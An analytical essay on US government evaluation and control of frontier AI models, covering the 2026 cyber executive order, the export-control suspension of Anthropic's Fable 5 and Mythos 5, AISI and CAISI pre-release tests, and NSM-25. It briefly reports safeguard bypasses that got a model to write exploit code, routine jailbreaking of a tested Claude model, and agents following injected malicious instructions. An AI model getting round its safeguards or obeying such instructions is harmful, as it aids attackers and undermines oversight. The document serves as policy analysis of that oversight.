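In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and so could help people break into computer systems. Until then, the administration had favoured a hands-off approach to AI companies. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) lists Mythos among the developments that led the administration to reconsider, along with evidence of models getting around their developers' restrictions. By early May, news organisations were reporting that the White House might require approval of new models before release.

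Trump chose a voluntary system, at least on paper. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives in full. He told officials to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. Officials develop a classified method of measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is above the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
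3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences.

The partners would usually use the model before its public release, so the total delay could be longer than 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick explained in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier version of the order had proposed a 90-day review.

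The order gives NIST a smaller role than it had under the 2024 agreements. The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work and consult NIST among other bodies.

| | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements of May 2026 | Order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, alongside the first two | Any developer with a "covered frontier model" that takes part |
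| Officials in charge | AISI, sharing feedback with the UK AISI | CAISI, with evaluators from across government | The Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency |
| Main subject | Capabilities and safety risks | National security capabilities and risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
| Time before release | Not announced | Not announced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model |

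Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that the clause conceded little, because the administration could not lawfully have created such a system without citing a statute or getting Congress to pass one.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. If so, the work started about six weeks before Trump signed the order. Anthropic listed contacts in the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies. This is clearer evidence of private outside input than anything in NIST's announcement of the 2024 agreements, and it came from a company whose models the government would be reviewing.

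### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, the UK AISI and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

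Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The directive could apply to employees in Anthropic's own offices because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

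Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The cause turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that other companies had also warned the administration about the models.

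Anthropic said the bypass exposed nothing that made Fable unusually dangerous. It tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If this is right, taking Fable away from hundreds of millions of people protected almost nobody, since an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion. Officials may have worried on 12 June that the same trick would unlock more than the report showed, which would have been reasonable with a three-day-old model.

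The two sides then negotiated daily. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. However, the classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reported that its researchers considered both "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

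Testing did not protect Anthropic from the directive. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch it used a different power to force the model off the market. Nothing NIST announced in 2024 or May 2026 committed the government to accept its own evaluators' findings, so a developer could cooperate fully and still be forced to withdraw its product. However, CAISI's experience with the safeguards probably helped settle the dispute in 18 days, because officials had someone who could check Anthropic's fix.

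By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had promised designated officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote that the department could reconsider its decision and reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic did not meet these commitments, according to *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

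### Has testing become licensing?

OpenAI was preparing its own release while Anthropic's models were offline. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI did not want such a process to "become the long-term default", according to *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

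Critics on the right and the left reached similar conclusions about these events. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that a supposedly voluntary programme had become a mandatory system of pre-release approval. Adam Conner argued this at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that once the government had forced one company to withdraw its models, every other developer had to treat the government's requests as threats.

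Lutnick's words support this. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), he wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Still, two cases in one month do not prove that every new model needs permission. An ordinary licensing system also has published criteria and some way to appeal. Developers in 2026 had neither, so they were less secure in practice than licence holders, though freer in theory.

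The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered did little to clear this up. Officials finished it by the August deadline, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but refused to publish it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting on 4 August.

Most public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but that a person familiar with the briefing said neither condition was clearly defined. Developers would submit models nearly ready to launch. The government would keep them in high-security environments, and the developer's employees might have limited access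 during the review. That could address a gap, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it.

The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. The framework also leaves out the Chinese models that worry US officials most. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that a voluntary framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

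Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work instead of the security services.

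The framework was still secret in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could end the joint work with Britain that AISI announced in 2024.

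## The first government tests of unreleased models

In late 2024 AISI and the UK AISI published joint evaluations of two models they had tested before release: Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. On most tests, both did about as well as models that had already been released.

### Dates and access

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
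|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release, for an undisclosed number of days | Before release, for an undisclosed number of days |
| Release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Publication of the results | 19 November 2024 | 18 December 2024 |
| Version tested | A pre-release version | An early version with technical faults and without all its planned safety measures |
| Subjects | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
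| Comparison models | The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |

In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention only a "limited period of access". If AISI received the model after announcing its agreement with Anthropic on 29 August, it had less than eight weeks to try its tests on practice tasks, look for faults, adjust the set-up, run everything properly and write up the findings.

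The evaluators found o1 harder to test. The version they received often made mistakes in calling software tools and formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff adjusted the prompts, added ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran the full set of tests again. Specialists from the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency helped AISI with the cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

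### What a capture-the-flag score means

Most of the cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from security competitions. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system with a deliberate weakness. Anyone who exploits the weakness can read the flag, so submitting it proves that the attack worked. A computer can mark the answer without judging its quality.

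A language model only produces text, so the evaluators built software that let it act. The software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps it had taken. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the output in the next message. In AISI's tests, an attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag or had used 100 messages.

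AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had collected from four professional-level competitions. Each model tried every challenge ten times. The main score, pass@10, is the share of challenges a model solved at least once. This suits hacking because an attacker needs to get in only once. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges, or 32.5%, and the best comparison model solved 14.

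The evaluators also calculated a standard error for their average scores, which estimates how much a score might have changed if they had picked different challenges. With only 40 challenges, it was seven or eight percentage points, so Claude's deficit of one challenge, or 2.5 points, is too small to show a difference in ability.

On the same set of challenges, o1 scored 45% and the best comparison models scored 35%, with standard errors of about eight points each. That difference alone could be due to chance, but o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of the others did. On one of those three, which had taken the fastest human team 42 minutes, o1 succeeded in all ten attempts and the other models in none. Chance can't plausibly explain that, though three challenges are too few to show how much better o1 was at cryptography in general.

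Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge. Neither Claude nor o1 solved any of the 16 that took longer than 75 minutes, the hardest of which took almost 25 hours.

### The main scores

The UK AISI had its own set of 47 cyber challenges. Of these, 32 were private, which reduced the risk that a model had seen their answers in training. Experts rated the difficulty of the challenges. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, while a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience.

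The US AISI tested models' ability to develop AI with MLAgentBench, in which a model tries to improve another AI system, such as one that identifies sea creatures in photographs. A score of 0% means the model made no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means it matched the best human result. The UK AISI added tests of software engineering and general reasoning.

| Test | Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
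|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% | 45.0% ± 8.0 | 35.0% ± 7.6 |
| Cybench, average success per attempt | 26.5% ± 6.6 | 25.8% ± 6.5 | 34.5% ± 7.1 | 29.8% ± 6.9 |
| UK cyber challenges, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | 57.3% ± 7.3 | 46.2% ± 5.3 | 47.7% ± 4.0 | 48.7% ± 6.9 |
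| UK software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The figures after "±" are one standard error. Claude's lead at apprentice level comes from one challenge out of 14. The report on o1 gives the model's apprentice score as 36% in the detailed results but 46% in the summary; NIST's web page uses 36%.

The standard errors understate the uncertainty in the scores because they leave out the effect of the evaluators' set-up. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on sale since June, scored 46% on MLAgentBench in the November report and 30% in the December one. This 16-point drop is larger than the 11-point lead that the upgraded Claude had over it in November. Between the two reports, AISI had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and allowed more messages in each. The December average also omits one of the nine tasks, but this accounts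 for only about two points of the drop.

The technical faults probably held o1 back too. In one group of UK tasks, a model had to get correct answers using tools that might be broken. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview succeeded 73% of the time and o1 only 24%. The newer model is unlikely to have become that much worse at reasoning, and the evaluators said that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of their tests. The UK AISI also said it had not had enough time to find the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

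Hints did not help Claude much. On one challenge it had failed, the UK AISI gave it the correct strategy and an outline of the code, but Claude still could not produce a working attack. This is useful evidence of how much it could have helped an inexperienced hacker in October 2024, and a success rate alone would not have provided it.

#### Outside contributions to the tests

Much of the test material came from outside government. AISI relied on public academic collections, which it repaired and adapted. The UK AISI adapted just over half of its software and reasoning task groups from METR, a nonprofit that grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center. METR also supplied most of the estimates of how long the tasks took human experts.

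METR's contribution is clearer than most of those in the disputes over RAND and the fellowships, because both reports cite its work openly. That work affected what officials could measure, but it is not evidence that METR persuaded either government to test models, since both had already decided to do so.

### Biology

AISI tested both models on five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice exam on practical biology, and compared them with PhD-level experts. The questions cover reading DNA and protein sequences, planning how to copy genes, fixing faulty laboratory procedures, and interpreting figures and tables from papers.

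Claude did worse than the experts on three of the five sets, about as well on tables and slightly better on sequences. It beat them on sequences only when AISI gave it a programming environment with biology software. The experts could also use software, so this was the fairer comparison. Even with the same kind of tools, o1 did worse than the experts on every set except tables. However, it matched them on the gene-copying questions when AISI asked it each one 20 times and took the most frequent answer.

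A model can do well on a multiple-choice exam by ruling out wrong answers. To check for this, AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce the answer itself. Its accuracy fell on most types of question, though many of its errors were tiny, such as giving a length of 380 when the answer was 379.

None of this directly measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI tested ordinary research skills, not weapons-related ones. It said it was uncertain how o1's biological abilities translated into real risks, and that studies of people using AI in a laboratory would give a better indication. NIST's draft guide to measuring such help, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), came two years later. The UK AISI also tested biology but withheld its findings on both models, so the public saw only part of the evidence on one of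 the main dangers named in Biden's 2023 order.

### Did the tests change anything?

The institutes gave their findings to each company before it released its model. Neither company has announced that the findings led it to change the model or delay the launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint testing and mentions a separate assessment by METR. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) also confirms the tests but leaves out the results. Either company could have fixed a problem without disclosing it, since nothing NIST announced required disclosure.

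The companies had little reason to delay release because of the scores, since models about as good at hacking were already on sale. But according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, both institutes found that people could routinely get around the built-in safeguards in the version of Claude they tested, which was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. Anthropic released the model on 22 October, and the public learned of the finding four weeks later. The o1 results came out 13 days after that model's release.

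The evaluators warned against using the results to decide whether either model was safe or appropriate for release. They called the findings preliminary and said they had covered only some of the relevant dangers. They had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they expected ordinary users to find better ways of using the models. The scores are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. Comparisons between models were also unreliable, partly because the evaluators had tuned their software mainly for Claude in the first test.

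The tests could have caught a large jump in ability, which is the best argument for having a safety institute even if it won't say whether a model is safe. If o1 had solved the challenge that took human experts almost 25 hours, officials would have known before its public release, though they could not have stopped it. The tests also gave AISI practice and baseline results, both of which it needed when Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October and told it to seek tests of at least two models.

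### CAISI's published evaluations of 2025 and 2026

After AISI became CAISI, its best-known published evaluations were of Chinese models that were already available. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed it to study Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which also covered their cost, security, political censorship and popularity. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* opens with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates".

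Some of the findings mattered for safety whatever their political use. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. But CAISI was now mostly trying to measure how far China was behind, whereas in 2024 AISI had tested whether a new American model could do anything dangerous that existing models could not. CAISI went on to evaluate Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST described as the most capable Chinese model at its release, and GLM-5.2, in an assessment that NIST (2026) published in July.

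The methods improved. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, CAISI combined results from many benchmarks with a technique designed for school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together and put the models on a single scale. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty will solve it half the time, and an extra 200 points triples its odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of 28 points. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier, but based on DeepSeek's own figures, the gap appeared to be two months.

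CAISI's figure deserves more trust. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. It also held computing budgets and supporting software constant across models, an improvement on the 2024 comparisons. Still, a delay measured in months is more useful for judging a race with China than for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous.

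An evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 was closer to the original purpose. CAISI again worked with the UK AISI, and they published the results a week after the model's release but before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack.

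For that comparison, the institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, as developers often allow in government tests. CAISI has published little about its tests of unreleased American models.

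## The October 2024 National Security Memorandum

Biden signed NSM-25 on 24 October 2024, two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude that AISI had tested. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, and *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called it by far the most comprehensive statement yet of American national security policy on AI. Most of it is public. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), held the day before the signing, an official told reporters that a classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries.

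The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), has three objectives:

- The United States should lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- The government should use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards.
- The government should help build a stable international framework for governing AI.

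The memorandum puts tests of commercial models under its first objective, along with attracting foreign experts, building data centres and keeping out spies. Biden's officials treated safety testing as part of how a country stays ahead.

NSM-25 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition contains no figure for training compute, so it can't go out of date the way a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could. But a company just behind the leaders would have trouble working out whether its model counted. That uncertainty mattered little in practice because NSM-25 imposed no duties on companies.

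### AISI's instructions

Section 3.3 made AISI the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary tests of frontier models, before and after release. An official on the press call described the memorandum as a "formal charter" for the institute. Until then, AISI had rested on an administration announcement and its place inside NIST, so a charter from the president gave it firmer standing, although the next president could withdraw it.

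Biden gave AISI 180 days to "pursue" tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". AISI had to assess whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these abilities.

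The last two are less familiar subjects for a national security document. The third concerns a model that does harm without a person directing each step. The fourth concerns a model that could produce more dangerous models, which would make the safeguards on any single product much less useful. AISI was far from measuring this. Its closest test in 2024 measured whether a model could improve systems such as an image classifier, and a good score is weak evidence that the model could build a dangerous model from scratch.

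AISI was to send its findings, with any suggested fixes, to the developer, the national security adviser and other agencies before the model's release. If AISI or another agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would pass the warning to the developer. This arrangement kept companies from hearing different things from the NSA, the Energy Department and NIST, but it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

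A reporter on the press call asked whether the administration wanted to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into firm obligations. An official replied that discussions with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was mainly about "making commitments ourselves as a government".

AISI also had 180 days to publish guidance for developers. The guidance had to explain how to measure a model's usefulness for chemical and biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, how to prevent misuse, and how to check that the preventive measures worked. It also had to cover the use of models to harass or impersonate people, and how to manage risk from before development through release. AISI also had to develop or recommend benchmarks for general abilities in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

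AISI had to report to the president on its safety assessments within 270 days, and every year after that. The report would cover AISI's findings, whether it had thought any fixes necessary and whether those fixes had worked. AISI also had to judge whether the testing methods were adequate, so the president would have learned how far to trust the rest of the report. This was a sensible requirement, because AISI's first two evaluations carried long warnings about their own limits.

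AISI's tests were also supposed to consider privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression where appropriate. But Biden did not give AISI the job of judging whether the government should use a particular system for national security. He left that decision to the agency that wanted to use it.

### Classified tests at the NSA and the Energy Department

AISI led the unclassified testing, and Biden divided the classified testing among agencies that already held the relevant secrets. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of models' ability to detect, generate or worsen cyber threats.

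Biden gave the Energy Department, which designs and maintains America's nuclear weapons, responsibility for testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, and removed nuclear risk from AISI's list. The department had 120 days to seek to develop its own ability to test models, including automated tests, a way for human experts to question a model, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models onto its secure machines. Within 180 days it had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after receiving it. The evaluators had to test the model as they received it and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more dangerous, which gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights.

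The department also had to tell the president each year whether any corrective action was needed, including steps to prevent disclosure of nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. This is the closest section 3.3 comes to imposing a legal duty on developers, as its other instructions on commercial models depend on consent.

Chemical and biological testing moved more slowly. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and AISI had 210 days to write a roadmap for future classified tests, and the Energy Department had 270 days to set up a pilot facility. The roadmap was to cover how to keep the tests from being mistaken for weapons development. The concern was reasonable, since checking whether a model can help design a pathogen may involve work that looks to other countries like weapons research.

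Any agency that ran or paid for safety tests had to give AISI the results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Biden also told eight agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, which could include interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The National Science Foundation was to bring universities and scientific publishers together to agree on voluntary practices for publishing biological and chemical models that someone might misuse.

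### Limits on the government's own use of AI

The White House published a companion document on the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). It covers every kind of AI that agencies use in national security systems, not only frontier models. National security systems are the computers used for intelligence work, military command, weapons and similar activities. Officials kept the framework separate partly so they could amend it more easily.

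The framework forbids nine kinds of use. Agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion;
- infer someone's emotional state without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone;
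- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based only on AI output without a clear warning;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Several of these bans restate existing law, since agencies already had no right to suppress speech unlawfully. Qualifiers such as "solely" also narrow them. An agency that tracked a protester partly because of the protest and partly for another reason might not be tracking the person "solely" for exercising a right. *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which experts annotated the documents for the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, makes a similar complaint about narrow drafting. The nuclear ban is the clearest of the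 nine and the hardest to get around.

The framework allowed other risky uses, which it called "high-impact", with safeguards. They included tracking people in real time by their faces or other biometric data for military or police action, and labelling someone a suspected terrorist. From day 180, an agency had to write down the expected benefits and risks of such a system, test it in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. The agency also had to train operators, guard against excessive trust in the system, and monitor it after deployment. It was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. An existing Pentagon directive, 3000.09, continued to govern weapons that use AI.

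Each agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, and renew the waiver, if following the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer had to inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Departments would publish the number of waivers every year, but not the reasons for them. The weak point was that the officer who decided on waivers was also responsible for removing barriers to AI, advocating its benefits inside the agency, and chairing the agency's AI governance board or choosing its chair.

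### The deadlines and the change of president

Biden left office 88 days after the memorandum was issued. Only two of the about 30 dated tasks in its public text were due before then, and the framework added two more.

| Day | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | The Defense Department and the director of national intelligence set up a working group on buying AI |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Agencies' chief AI officers form a coordination group |
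| 60 | 23 December 2024 | Agencies that lack a chief AI officer and a governance board create them, under the framework |
| **88** | **20 January 2025** | **Trump takes office** |
| 90 | 22 January 2025 | Officials review intelligence priorities and meet to discuss faster visas for experts |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | The NSA develops its cyber tests, and the Energy Department seeks a nuclear testing capability |
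| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI pursues its two tests and publishes guidance; the Energy Department finishes its first nuclear evaluation; the framework's safeguards take effect |
| 210 | 22 May 2025 | Agencies finish the roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 270 | 21 July 2025 | The first annual reports reach the president |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | Officials finish guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

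All 13 dated tasks in section 3.3 fell to Biden's successor. Signing the memorandum earlier would not have helped much. The 2023 order required a draft memorandum by 26 July 2024, and if Biden had signed that draft the same day, AISI's 180-day deadline would still have fallen two days after the inauguration. The officials who set these deadlines knew when the election was. They may have thought that AISI and the Energy Department needed the time, or expected a Democratic successor to continue the work.

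The clearest result came on 20 November 2024, when AISI set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presents it as a way of carrying out the memorandum's instruction that agencies work together. AISI chaired it. The first members came from:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
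- the Department of Homeland Security, including the federal cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

They were to develop new tests, assess risks together and run joint red-team exercises, on subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. Specialists from four of these bodies helped with the evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that AISI published a month later. That cooperation may have begun before the taskforce, but the taskforce gave AISI a regular way to reach people with security clearances and knowledge of weapons. It survived the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

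AISI carried out at least one of the two tests Biden had asked for, on OpenAI's o1, which came out after he signed the memorandum. Its test of the upgraded Claude does not strictly count, because Anthropic had released that model before Biden signed. AISI did not publish a second joint evaluation of an unreleased American model before the April deadline, though it could have tested one without announcing it. Biden had only told it to "pursue" the tests.

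It is much less clear how many of the other tasks agencies completed. The progress reports went to the president through the national security adviser and did not have to be published. After 20 January, officials who missed a deadline in the previous president's memorandum probably faced few consequences.

### Who wrote it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, shared responsibility for drafting the memorandum. On the day it was published, he thanked colleagues from the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department for producing it, in a speech to military and intelligence students (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*). Officials on the press call said the policy process took about a year and that a group of lawyers worked alongside it.

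Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a more direct account that December in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). A speaker earlier that day had thought that the 2023 order and NSM-25 read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that they were "written by the same people". He called the memorandum's instruction on energy, which had gone to the White House chief of staff's office, where he worked, "the tasking that we gave to ourselves". His remarks indicate that the officials who had to carry out some of the memorandum's instructions had also written them.

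Tantum Collins, the former Google DeepMind employee whom Ted Cruz had named, also worked on AI at the National Security Council. His Penguin Random House author biography, *Tantum Collins*, gives his title as Director for Technology and National Security, which Buchanan had previously held, but does not mention NSM-25. Someone in that post would very likely have worked on the memorandum, but this is a guess from the job title.

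Officials told CSIS that early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. One was NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a large American arms build-up against the Soviet Union. This influence helps explain why the memorandum opens with radar and submarines and does not cover testing until its third section.

#### Who the drafters consulted

Sullivan said he had met scientists, entrepreneurs, heads of AI laboratories, cloud companies, engineers and civil society advocates over four years. They agreed that AI was having a profound effect but disagreed about what would happen next. Some expected rapid progress within the decade, while others thought AI had reached a plateau or soon would. Sullivan concluded that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities. His list is broad and contains no names, so it doesn't show whose views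 counted most.

The best-documented consultation tied to NSM-25 was about electricity. In September 2024 the chief of staff, the national security adviser and the head of the National Economic Council met the chief executives of AI companies, along with chip makers, data centre builders and utilities. Buchanan said they met before the memorandum came out "because we knew it was coming". The companies, which wanted more power stations, explained what was delaying new data centres, and the government then tried to speed up permits. NSM-25 directed the chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permitting and approvals, so the companies' contribution is fairly easy to see.

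Neither Sullivan, in his speech, nor the officials on the press call named an outside organisation that supplied text on safety. This is weak evidence that none did, because the National Security Council does not normally publish its drafts. RAND staff helped to draft the part of the 2023 order that includes section 4.8, which ordered the memorandum. This does not establish that they worked on that section, let alone on a memorandum that officials finished a year later. Much of section 3.3 of the memorandum described testing that AISI was already doing, so the drafters could have taken the programme from colleagues at the Commerce Department.

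### Safety and speed

Section 3.3 of NSM-25, which covers safety, has 13 of the memorandum's roughly 30 dated tasks, more than any other section. But officials did not present the memorandum mainly as a safety measure. *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) quotes the administration as saying that the purpose was to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI". Lael Brainard, Biden's chief economic adviser, drew attention to the lead in the most advanced models, which the memorandum treated as vital to national security (*Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard*, 2024).

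Sullivan referred to China repeatedly in his speech, though the memorandum's public text does not mention it. He warned that America could have the best models and still lose its advantage if a rival put its own to use faster. He wanted agencies to adopt the most advanced systems soon after companies developed them, and he mentioned testing before release in only one sentence.

The memorandum included several measures on competition. Biden made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI experts to the United States. Agencies had to identify weak points in the AI supply chain, including chips, and how a foreign power might attack them. Officials who review foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training methods or model weights. Tracking foreign spying on American AI companies became a top intelligence priority, which Sullivan said would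 mean more money and staff.

Sullivan said the country might need to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. Total US generating capacity was about 1,250 gigawatts, according to CSIS. Biden could do little to expand it by memorandum, because Congress controls the money and states and local governments control many of the permits. NSM-25 also provided no new money for testing. Sullivan said the administration wanted Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements.

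Officials denied that safety and speed conflicted. "You can go faster when you go safer," Buchanan told CSIS, and both he and Sullivan gave the example of railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. The comparison proves little about AI. An official on the press call made the better argument that agencies experiment less when nobody has told them what they may do. CSIS added that government staff fear for their careers if they break a rule they have never heard of. That sounds right for ordinary uses. For a high-impact use, though, an agency would surely take longer if it had to assess, test, evaluate and monitor the system, and the drafters evidently thought the delay was worth it.

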